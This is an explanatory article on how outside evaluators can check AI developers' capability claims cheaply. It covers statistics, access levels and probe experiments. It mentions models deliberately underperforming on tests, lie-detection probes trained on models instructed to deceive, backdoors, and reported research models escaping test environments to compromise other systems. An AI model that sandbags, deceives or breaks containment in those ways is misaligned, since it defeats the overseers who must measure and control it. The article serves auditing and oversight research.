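# Query-Efficient Auditing of AI Developers' Capability Measurements

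## Checking a developer's measurement without repeating it

Query-efficient auditing is the study of how an outside party can check an AI company's measurement of its own model with much less work than the measurement took. The company (the developer) publishes a claim, such as that its model solves 70% of a certain kind of programming task. The outside party (the evaluator) may be a government institute, a non-profit testing group or a hired auditor. It has no particular reason to trust the developer, and it can run perhaps a few hundred tests, while the developer ran thousands.

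Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked on the closely related problem of how a weak checker can rely on a strong party it does not trust. An interactive proof is a question-and-answer procedure for doing this. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) adapt this theory to AI testing. They call the developer the prover or model owner, and the evaluator the verifier or auditor.

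### How a capability measurement comes about

A measurement starts from a set of tasks, such as exam questions, bugs in real software or simulated break-ins to a computer network. The developer gives each task to the model, often inside a scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools, run code and work through many steps. A grader then decides whether the model's output counts as a success. The grader may be a program that tests the code, another AI model or a human expert. The developer stores the task, the output (for a long run, the whole transcript) and the grade as one record. The score is usually the share of records with a passing grade.

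That share can estimate two different quantities, which NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in its document AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on one fixed list of items, and generalized accuracy is the rate over the larger population of similar questions. A developer whose model passed 700 of 1,000 tasks knows its benchmark accuracy more precisely than its generalized accuracy. If the tasks were a random draw, the usual 95% margin on the generalized figure is about 3 percentage points either way. Few people care about those particular 1,000 tasks, so claims about what a model can do are mostly about the larger population.

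### Where the number can go wrong

Suppose the true rate over the population is 65% and the developer reports 70% after 1,000 runs. Different faults can produce the same five-point gap.

The crudest way to falsify the measurement is to make up results. The developer only has to replace fifty failures with invented successes. The other 950 records are genuine, so a reader who checks a handful will probably see nothing odd.

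The records may also be genuine but incorrectly graded. If there are 650 real successes and 350 failures, a grader that passes one in seven failures adds 50 false successes, for a reported total of 700. This can happen without dishonesty. Couteau and colleagues expect the developer and the evaluator to occasionally label ambiguous outputs differently, especially in tests of safety, ethics or cultural appropriateness, where people dispute whether a correct answer exists.

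A biased sample of tasks distorts the score even when every record is accurate. If half the tasks in the population are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, its true rate is 65%. But if 60% of the developer's sample is easy, the measured score is 70%. A related problem arises when the test, or something very like it, appeared in the model's training data. Couteau and colleagues mention reported cases of model owners who overfitted to a biased evaluation distribution and got results that did not generalize. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a testing programme that uses data models cannot have seen in advance, at first for models that handle images and text.

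A developer may also test one version of a model in March and sell another in May, after further training or with cheaper settings. The old score may still be about right for the new version, but nobody has shown that it is. Couteau and colleagues' guarantees hold only for a fixed model, source of tasks and scoring rule. Changing any of these makes a new claim that needs a new check.

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes extra training. Weak elicitation usually lowers the score. A model that solves 70% of tasks with a good scaffold might solve far fewer with a clumsy one. When a high score is bad for the developer, as in a test of skill at computer attacks, the developer has a reason to elicit weakly. The score would then be misleading even if all the records were real, all the grades were right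 and the sample was fair. Honest teams can also differ in how they elicit. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations, lists scaffolding design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent runs) among the extra considerations in tests of AI agents.

A developer can also report an accurate score but claim too much from it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, describes companies that test a model on a narrow task and then announce a broad ability such as "reasoning". A reader can find this problem by comparing the claim with the test, and rerunning the test would not reveal it.

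### Why the evaluator cannot run the test again

The most obvious reason to check a developer's measurement without repeating it is cost. A thousand runs of a task that takes an agent hours, each graded by an expert, may be a routine expense for a large AI company but far more than an outside group can afford.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition may tempt developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that limited outside access makes this easier. They add that developers commonly justify the limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Some of these reasons are sound. *Position* (2026), which asks the NeurIPS conference to require reproducibility standards for safety claims about frontier AI, accepts that some supporting material cannot be made public and that some cannot be shared even with confidential reviewers. When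 even confidential reviewers cannot see the material, it recommends scaling down the claim.

An evaluator with the money and access to repeat a measurement may still not know which settings to use. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and looked for the settings that a second party would need to rerun each test. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, most often the maximum output length or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave 0.0%. These figures cover only the public records that the researchers'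 software collected, and the developers may well have the settings in their own files.

The missing settings matter because scores depend on them. Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection had results from more than one party. Among 181 groups of results where several organisations reported the same metric, 94 had a spread above the study's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling noise, and the organisations often used different set-ups, so this is not evidence of 94 false reports. But an evaluator who reruns a test without knowing the developer's settings, and gets 64% where the developer got 70%, has learned rather little.

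### What a reader can check from the published documents

An auditor who cannot rerun an evaluation may not be able to check it by reading the developer's documents either. In *From Claim to Check*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Archie Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and examined whether an outsider could validate each one from the information released with it. He scored the claims on a six-field rubric for whether somebody else could reproduce the result. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test protocol was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation.

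Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample for estimating a percentage. The rubric also measures whether a claim can be checked, so a claim that fails it may still be true. A larger study from the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, had somewhat more favorable results. Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. He judged 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported. Most claims in each study failed to meet its standard, but the two percentages do not estimate the same quantity, because the documents differ and "well supported" is probably an easier standard than "directly verifiable".

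Better wording and fuller protocols would fix two of Chaudhury's three failures. Missing access is harder to fix, and Thorsten Holz discusses it in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026). Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from tests of unreleased models and from containment experiments stay largely inside the laboratories that produce them. He cites disclosures made a few weeks earlier by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Outsiders may not even know that such an incident has occurred. A published score is easier to check, since the developer has at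 least committed itself to a number.

To test that number, an evaluator therefore needs something from the developer, whether an answer, a document, a stored record, a fresh run or direct access to the model. The evaluator then needs a procedure for reaching a verdict from a small amount of this material, and a way to judge how good that procedure is.

### Completeness, soundness and the tolerance gap

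A checking procedure either accepts or rejects a developer's claim. It is complete if an honest developer with a true claim passes with high probability, and sound if a false claim fails with high probability, whatever the developer does. An evaluator can trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim, but it is difficult to achieve both with few queries.

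The completeness guarantee assumes that the developer follows the prescribed steps. The soundness guarantee, as Couteau and colleagues define it, must hold against every possible strategy, including that of a cheating developer with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the model and the tasks. The only limit on such a developer is that it cannot foresee the evaluator's random choices.

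Distinguishing a true success rate of 70% from one of 69.99% by sampling would take impractically many samples. The evaluator therefore fixes two distances between the true success rate, p, and the claimed rate, c.

- If |p − c| ≤ ε_c, the procedure must accept with high probability.
- If |p − c| > ε_f, it must reject with high probability.
- In between, either verdict is allowed.

The tolerance gap, g = ε_f − ε_c, is the width of the range in which the evaluator gives no guarantee. A narrower gap makes the check more precise but requires more work.

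"High probability" also needs a number. The error probability is the chance of a wrong verdict in a case covered by the procedure's guarantee. Couteau and colleagues allow an error probability of one third in each direction. This high limit is conventional in the theory because repetition reduces the error quickly. If an evaluator runs such a procedure 23 times with fresh randomness and accepts the majority verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict drops below 5%. In practice, the evaluator would more likely take one larger sample to reduce the error.

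For example, a developer might claim that its model solves 70% of a population of tasks, so c = 0.70. The evaluator must accept the claim if it is exactly true and reject it if it is off by more than 5 percentage points, so ε_c = 0, ε_f = 0.05 and g = 0.05. The evaluator tolerates a 5% probability of each kind of mistake, so on average at most one honest developer in twenty fails, and at most one claim in twenty that is off by more than 5 points passes. This 5% is unrelated to the 5-point difference in success rates. If the true rate is 67%, the developer has overstated its result, but by too little for the evaluator to guarantee either acceptance or rejection.

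The example covers errors in both directions, with true rates either below 65% or above 75%. A developer that wants customers gains from a score that is too high, and one that wants to avoid safety restrictions gains from a score that is too low.

Setting ε_c to zero is a simplification. An honest developer that ran 1,000 tasks knows the population rate only to within about 3 points, and failing the developer for that error would be unfair. A more forgiving evaluator could accept errors of up to 3 points and reject those above 8, which would keep the gap at 5 points.

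### Three separate costs

For each test, the evaluator has to pay to obtain a task, run the model on it and grade the output. A count of tests doesn't separate these costs. Couteau and colleagues count the cost of obtaining tasks separately but combine the costs of running and grading. Those two can differ widely, so it helps to keep all three apart.

The most expensive step may be obtaining tasks, running the model, or grading its answers, depending on the claim. Checking a claim about how a chatbot treats its real users requires real conversations, which are difficult to collect while protecting privacy and sampling fairly. When synthetic tasks are enough, a program can generate them for almost nothing. Running the model is cheap for a multiple-choice question but expensive for an agent that works for hours. Grading costs almost nothing when software can compare an answer with a key, but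 a great deal when a specialist has to read a long laboratory protocol.

A checking method can greatly reduce one of these and leave another unchanged. The usual unit is a query, which is either one run of the model together with its grade or one stored record that the evaluator opens and checks. Opening a record is often much cheaper than a new run, because the developer has already found the task and paid for the run. The evaluator pays only to look at the result and, if it wishes, grade it again.

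## What an evaluator can ask for and what each kind of answer is worth

An evaluator can ask for access to a stored record or for a new run of the model. Asking the developer to confirm a figure in writing is less demanding, and asking for permission to retrain the model is far more intrusive. Each request can expose only some of the faults that turn a true rate of 65% into a reported 70%. Most also reveal something the developer would rather keep secret.

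*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's access into three parts. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. Model information is what the developer discloses about its training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safeguards. The time frame is how long the evaluator has to work. The taxonomy is for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, but an evaluator can make the same requests when checking a claim about programming tasks.

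There are three levels of model access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers and some ways to adjust the model. White-box access gives the evaluator all of the internals. Charnock and colleagues similarly grade information as minimal, substantial or comprehensive.

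### Assurances, method documents and tables of results

A written assurance is the easiest thing to ask for. The evaluator asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether any internal run contradicts the published 70%, and a responsible person at the company signs the answer. Charnock and colleagues count such attestations as minimal disclosure and mention that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received one from OpenAI. The developer reveals almost nothing by signing. The request can catch carelessness, because an honest team may discover a conflicting result it had overlooked. It cannot catch dishonesty, because a developer that invents fifty results can also sign a false statement, so an assurance has completeness but no soundness. It may still deter some developers, since a hidden result that is found later would be hard to explain as an oversight after a signed denial.

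A method document takes the developer a little more effort to provide. It describes where the tasks came from, how many the developer ran, which model version and scaffold it used, how many attempts it allowed and how the grader worked. A reader can use it to find, without making any queries, a score that belongs to an older version of the model, an output limit tight enough to suggest weak elicitation, or a broad claim based on a narrow set of tasks. But a developer can describe a careful test and then report numbers that the test never produced. The document also doesn't help an evaluator catch a faulty grader that its designers believe works.

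In the taxonomy, the sample size, the confidence intervals and a description of the method count as substantial disclosure. The architecture of an agent's scaffold counts as comprehensive disclosure, which is one level higher. A scaffold can change a model's performance considerably, so it is a trade secret in its own right.

The full table of results has one row for each run, with the task, its category and its grade. The evaluator can use it to recount the passes, look for missing or duplicated tasks, and compare the mix of tasks with the population. Suppose the table lists 600 easy tasks with 540 passes and 400 hard tasks with 160 passes, for an overall pass rate of 70%. If the population is half easy and half hard, the evaluator can reweight the two success rates, 90% and 40%, to get 65%, and so find that the original figure was five points too high. This works only if the developer labelled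 the tasks honestly and the evaluator knows what the population looks like.

An invented pass looks like any other pass in such a table, so the evaluator cannot tell from it whether the runs took place. The developer also reveals which kinds of task its model is bad at. If the rows include the text of the tasks, a leak could spoil the test for later models.

### Requests that better reporting would save

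Reuel and colleagues found that published results often lack the necessary settings, so evaluators have to ask for method documents. Reporting standards could solve much of this problem.

One reporting standard is STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, at first for chemical and biological tests. Charnock and colleagues cite it as a template developers can use to describe their evaluations more thoroughly without publishing anything that creates a security risk.

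*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes a more general format. An audit card accompanies an evaluation report and gives the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind it. It also covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The checklist includes the exact version of the system, the parts the auditors left out, the scaffold and tools they used, and the changes that would make the result obsolete. A developer that had listed those changes would find it hard to reuse an old score for a retrained model without comment.

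Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside groups, and few came close to this standard. The researchers scored each item from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive) based on how much the report disclosed, not how good the test was. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated but only 0.35 for access and resources. Seven of the 20 reports specified the auditors' resources, and none gave criteria for when the result would go out of date. Only two of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks in the study required or recommended that a report disclose the auditors' access.

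If developers completed such a template for every published score, an evaluator could skip the request for a method document and many of the questions it now settles by written assurance. It would still have to ask for the individual results, the transcripts and the runs. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to verify what a card discloses, and they point to formal scrutiny and occasional legal action in other fields. The standards would mainly eliminate requests that take little effort, but an evaluator with a week of access would still benefit from spending less of it finding out what the developer did.

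### Transcripts and regrading

A transcript shows every step of one run, and its value as evidence depends heavily on who picks it. A developer that has invented 50 of its 700 recorded passes can hand over transcripts from only the 650 real ones. An evaluator who draws at random from all 700 will get an invented one about once in 14 draws, but must then recognise it as invented. This may be hard, because the developer could have produced a convincing transcript afterwards by giving the model the answer or by repeating the task until it succeeded.

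Transcripts are better at showing why a run ended the way it did. A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill, because a tool crashed or because it refused to try, and the grade is the same in all three cases. According to Charnock and colleagues, full reports and transcripts can reveal whether a poor result reflects a real limit or inadequate testing. They can also help separate genuine good behaviour from memorised answers, or from behaviour that results from the model's awareness that it is being tested. But even an evaluator that reads many transcripts learns little about the tasks the developer left out.

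Confidentiality also begins to matter when an evaluator asks for transcripts. A transcript of a biology test may contain details about particular pathogens, and one from an agent may reveal the scaffold or a weakness in the safeguards. The developer can redact material that is not central to the result, restrict the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security, or require a non-disclosure agreement.

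Regrading requires less disclosure. The developer shares only the stored final outputs and can keep the model's reasoning and the scaffold private. The evaluator scores these outputs with its own grader, without running the model. This is the most direct test for the grader that passes one failure in seven, because 50 of the 700 recorded passes would turn into failures. If the developer benefits from a low score, the evaluator can regrade the recorded failures instead.

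Regrading cannot show who or what produced an output. If a person or a stronger model wrote a correct solution, the evaluator's grader will still pass it. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate entry for regrading, perhaps because they are mainly concerned with evaluators who test a model themselves. For an evaluator checking somebody else's test, though, regrading is among the methods that provide the most evidence for the effort.

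### Fresh runs on the evaluator's own tasks

Fresh runs do not rely on the developer's records. If the true rate is 65%, an evaluator that draws its own tasks, runs the model and grades the outputs will get a figure near 65%, even if the developer fabricated results, graded leniently or used a biased sample. New tasks also prevent answers memorised in training from raising the score.

A low result may still mean only that the evaluator's scaffold is worse than the developer's. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box results are sensitive to the elicitation techniques an evaluator chooses. The method document therefore becomes more valuable once the evaluator starts running the model, because the evaluator can then copy the developer's set-up and rule out a worse scaffold as the cause.

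The evaluator must also trust that the model behind the interface is the one the claim describes. Even an honest developer may still be changing the model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version tested before release can differ from the one deployed. An evaluator can avoid this by waiting to test the commercial product. The company then discloses nothing more, but its safety filters may hide what the model can do, and its request limits may keep the sample too small. For tests of dangerous skills, evaluators therefore ask for a version without refusal training, the ability to turn off the filters, and access to the model's reasoning, which helps them distinguish refusal from inability.

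Plain outputs also leak information about a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used ordinary API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train another model on its answers. The evaluator also reveals its tasks when it sends them to the developer's servers. The developer could then train on them, so the evaluator may need new ones for the next model.

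### Raw scores, activations and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Evaluators usually receive these as logarithms, called log-probabilities. The model computes the probabilities from its hidden activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

Log-probabilities can save queries. One run of a multiple-choice question yields a pass or a fail, but the log-probabilities may show directly that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who can see them to reach statistically significant results from fewer samples. The saving is probably much smaller for an agent that works for hours, since its success depends on thousands of tokens and on what its tools return.

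Activations are important when a model's outputs may be misleading, for example because the model is deliberately performing below its ability. Evaluators can train a detector on the activations to look for signs of this. But neither log-probabilities nor activations help with a biased sample, because they only show what happened within a run, and the bias arose before any run began.

The risk to the developer grows with the depth of access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out the width of a model's hidden layers. Full access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) might help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Developers can reduce this risk by providing access through an interface, which keeps the weights on their servers.

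With fine-tuning access, the evaluator trains the model further on its own examples. This is the strongest check on weak elicitation because it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. If a developer reports 20% on a test of computer attacks and a lightly fine-tuned copy scores 50%, the first figure was a poor guide to the danger. The 20% could still be accurate for the product as sold, since the fine-tuned copy is a different model. Fine-tuning also doesn't show whether the developer's records are genuine. It produces knowledge of harmful abilities and of ways around the safeguards, which an attacker could use if it leaked.

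### Packages of access

Charnock and colleagues group these requests into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it. They believe the levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
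|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions from during training, versions without refusal training, filters on or off | Assertions about internal runs, including any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, filter responses | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
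| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, full access to the filters | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They think companies can reach AL2 today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Actual test periods are often much shorter than 20 business days.

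The packages suit an evaluator who wants to discover what a model can do. They are less suited to checking a reported number, because they include transcripts only at AL3, together with gradients. An evaluator checking the 70% claim needs the stored records far more than the gradients. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, and the sensible mix here would be AL1 access to the model with AL3 information about the developer's tests.

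### Measuring the exchange rate between requests

A developer that refuses one request may agree to another, so it would help to know how much more of one resource an auditor needs to make up for having less of another. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by simulating audits with varying amounts of three resources: access (how far into the model the auditor could look), data (the number of queries), and compute (the size of the auditor's probe). The probe is a small neural network that estimates what the auditor wants to know from what the auditor can observe.

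Goyal and colleagues trained and tested a probe at each point on a grid of access depths and query counts, repeating each combination 64 times with different random choices. They then drew lines through the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a line connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other, and they call the two fungible. A better probe might exist, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

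They did this for three audit tasks: estimating a fairness gap, detecting swapped answers and detecting lies.

#### Fairness gaps

A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a fairness gap of 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, steering them towards gaps of different sizes. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers. A probe then estimated a classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained probes with between 500 and 200,000 parameters and tested them on 253 classifiers they had not used in training.

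The number of queries and the amount of compute affected accuracy most. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no predictions alone gave a quite accurate estimate.

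Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information and the auditor mostly needs enough of them. A success rate is also an average of graded outputs, so the same reasoning should apply to the claim of 70%, although the experiment did not include a success rate.

#### Swapped answers

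Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the probe could tell, from one query and one response, that a developer was lying about the model's outputs. In this task, the auditor sends a query, and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to some other input. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers of the same design. For every query, they picked a substitute input that reversed the prediction, had a raw score of similar strength, and otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible.

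The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

With yes-or-no predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. To detect that a "yes" should have been a "no", the probe would need prior information about the model. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05, bringing AUROC to about 0.69. An auditor with ample data and compute would do better, because the average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any depth.

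More queries helped up to about 100 per model, after which the gains levelled off. These queries produced training data. Goyal and colleagues put them to each of about 1,050 classifiers and collected an honest and a swapped response to every query. The result therefore does not show that an evaluator can catch a cheat with 100 queries alone. A real evaluator would also need a comparable collection of models whose honest answers it already knew.

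The result also depends on how the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the substitute was the nearest input with the opposite prediction. These substitutes lay close to the classifier's decision boundary and had raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection. Slightly more careful cheating removed most of that advantage. A developer could also fabricate activations to fit the original query. Goyal and colleagues consider this harder than faking an output but did not test it, so the probes are not sound in the strict sense.

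An evaluator may have a simpler option. If it can ask the model the same question through an ordinary customer account, it can compare the two answers without access to the model's hidden layers.

#### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

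The probe received the question and the reply without the hidden instructions. At higher levels it also received a summary of the log-probabilities, and then up to six hidden layers, starting near the output. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language model. They varied the number of labelled transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and the probe's size from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

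Access mattered most, but nearly all of its benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe received, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Compute hardly mattered, since a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. Increasing the transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them.

On average, 3,000 transcripts with text and log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With the reply text alone, 3,000 transcripts reached only 0.86. The results differed greatly between models, as these figures for the largest probe show.

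| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

The finding that more data cannot replace access rests largely on Qwen, one of the four models. Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.910 for more transcripts and 0.905 for the hidden layer. For Mistral, the thirtyfold increase in transcripts helped more than the hidden layer. The two helped equally for Gemma, and the layer helped slightly more for Llama.

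A more serious problem appeared when Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lie. In one, the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it answers a multiple-choice question of this sort differently than it does under neutral conditions. In a third, it claims the opposite of a character trait it normally claims. With all the transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

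More transcripts of the old kind did not fix this. For probes with hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, although it helped for some pairs of model and lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. Only the language model received that instruction, but the model's activations may carry traces of it. A model that lies for some other reason would leave no such traces.

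This limits what an evaluator gains by asking for activations. The evaluator can build a detector that looks excellent on lies it has produced itself, but has little reason to expect the same performance on the deception it is worried about. The average of 0.67 is better than nothing, but too low to establish whether a particular reply is honest.

### What can replace what

The two groups seem to disagree about whether an evaluator can trade one request for another. Charnock and colleagues write that the different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, an evaluator with black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, even if it has the full training data. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can be interchangeable. The conclusions differ partly because Charnock and colleagues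 weigh access against information and time, while Goyal and colleagues weigh it against queries and compute. Charnock and colleagues also concede that log-probabilities could partly make up for a short test period.

The experiments suggest a rule that fits both positions. An evaluator can replace deeper access with more queries when the outputs contain the information it needs, as they do for a fairness gap and should for a success rate. When the outputs don't contain it, as with yes-or-no answers from a developer that swaps them, no number of queries helps. Lie detection falls in between, and the number of queries needed to replace deeper access depends on the model.

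An evaluator cannot work out that rate during an audit. A researcher needs every level of access and must already know the right answers to trace the lines on the grid, so the work has to happen on open or purpose-built models. The evaluator then has to assume that the result carries over to a closed model. That is a large assumption here, because two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and even among the four language models, a rule drawn from Qwen would have been wrong for Mistral. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves do not represent all possible audits.

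The direction of the fairness result is more reliable than its size, because the direction follows from the arithmetic of averages. If a developer claims 70% but refuses to show its model's activations, the evaluator loses little evidence about that number, as long as it can be confident that the answers come from the model. A strict limit on the number of runs would weaken the check much more.

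## How many test runs an evaluator needs without the developer's help

If the developer gives the evaluator only ordinary access to the model, the evaluator has to check the claimed 70% with fresh runs, one on each of its own randomly drawn tasks. The number of runs this takes is the baseline that a more efficient method has to improve on.

### Hoeffding's bound

The observed share of passes, p̂, will rarely equal the true success rate, p. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how often the two differ by ε or more after n independent runs:

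P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

An evaluator that accepts a probability δ of missing by that much sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, which gives these numbers of runs:

| Margin (ε) | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 |
| 2.5 points | 2,952 |
| 2 points | 4,612 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |

The formula does not include the number of possible tasks or the true rate, so 738 runs are enough whether there are a million possible tasks or a billion. The evaluator only has to draw the tasks independently and at random.

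A margin of 5 points is too wide for testing the claim of 70%. After 738 runs, an observed share of 67% would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 70% or 65%. The evaluator needs a margin of half the tolerance gap, or 2.5 points, which requires 2,952 runs, nearly three times as many as the developer made in the example. It accepts the claim if the observed share is between 67.5% and 72.5%. A true claim then passes, and a claim that is off by more than 5 points fails, with at least 95% probability in each case.

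Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it holds for every true rate and every sample size. It guarantees the two error limits with 2,952 runs, while the usual normal approximation, which is accurate for samples this large, gives about 1,130. A method that needs fewer than 2,952 runs may therefore still need more than ordinary sampling does.

### Why more precision costs so much

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. For example, a fair coin is hard to tell from one that lands heads 55% of the time after 100 tosses, because the expected numbers of heads are 50 and 55 but each count typically strays by about 5. After 1,600 tosses, the coins are easy to tell apart, because the expected numbers are 800 and 880 and the typical deviation is only 20. The difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but chance variation grows only with its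 square root. If the second coin landed heads 51% of the time, the gap would be a fifth as wide, and the same degree of certainty would take 25 times as many tosses, or 40,000.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, use coins like these to prove that this growth applies to every testing method. They consider a model whose success rate is either slightly above or slightly below 50%. A precise enough estimate of the rate would show which it is, and determining that takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², even if the tester chooses each query after seeing all the earlier answers. The proof applies to an evaluator working alone. Couteau and colleagues prove separate lower bounds for the checks they study.

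The coin argument applies to success rates near 50%, and 70% is close enough. Near 0% or 100%, results vary much less, so the evaluator needs fewer runs.

### Claims that something never happens

A developer may claim that its coding agent never deletes a user's files without permission. If the agent deletes files without permission in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. So if an evaluator sees no unauthorized deletions in n runs, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

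An evaluator needs 299 clean runs to show that an agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1% of runs, and 29,956 to show that the rate is below 0.01%. The number of runs needed grows with 1/p instead of 1/ε², so 2,952 clean runs would be enough to put the rate below about 0.1%. But an agent that runs a million times a day could still delete files this way almost a thousand times a day.

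No number of clean runs can prove a claim of "never", though a single deletion would disprove it, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand what rate would be unacceptable. The bound also applies only to the kind of task the evaluator sampled. It is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve by searching for the one input that makes the agent misbehave.

### Several runs of the same task

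When tasks are scarce, an evaluator may run each one several times, but results from the same task are not independent. Running 295 tasks ten times each produces 2,950 results. If the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the nine repetitions of each task add nothing, and the evaluator has only 295 useful results.

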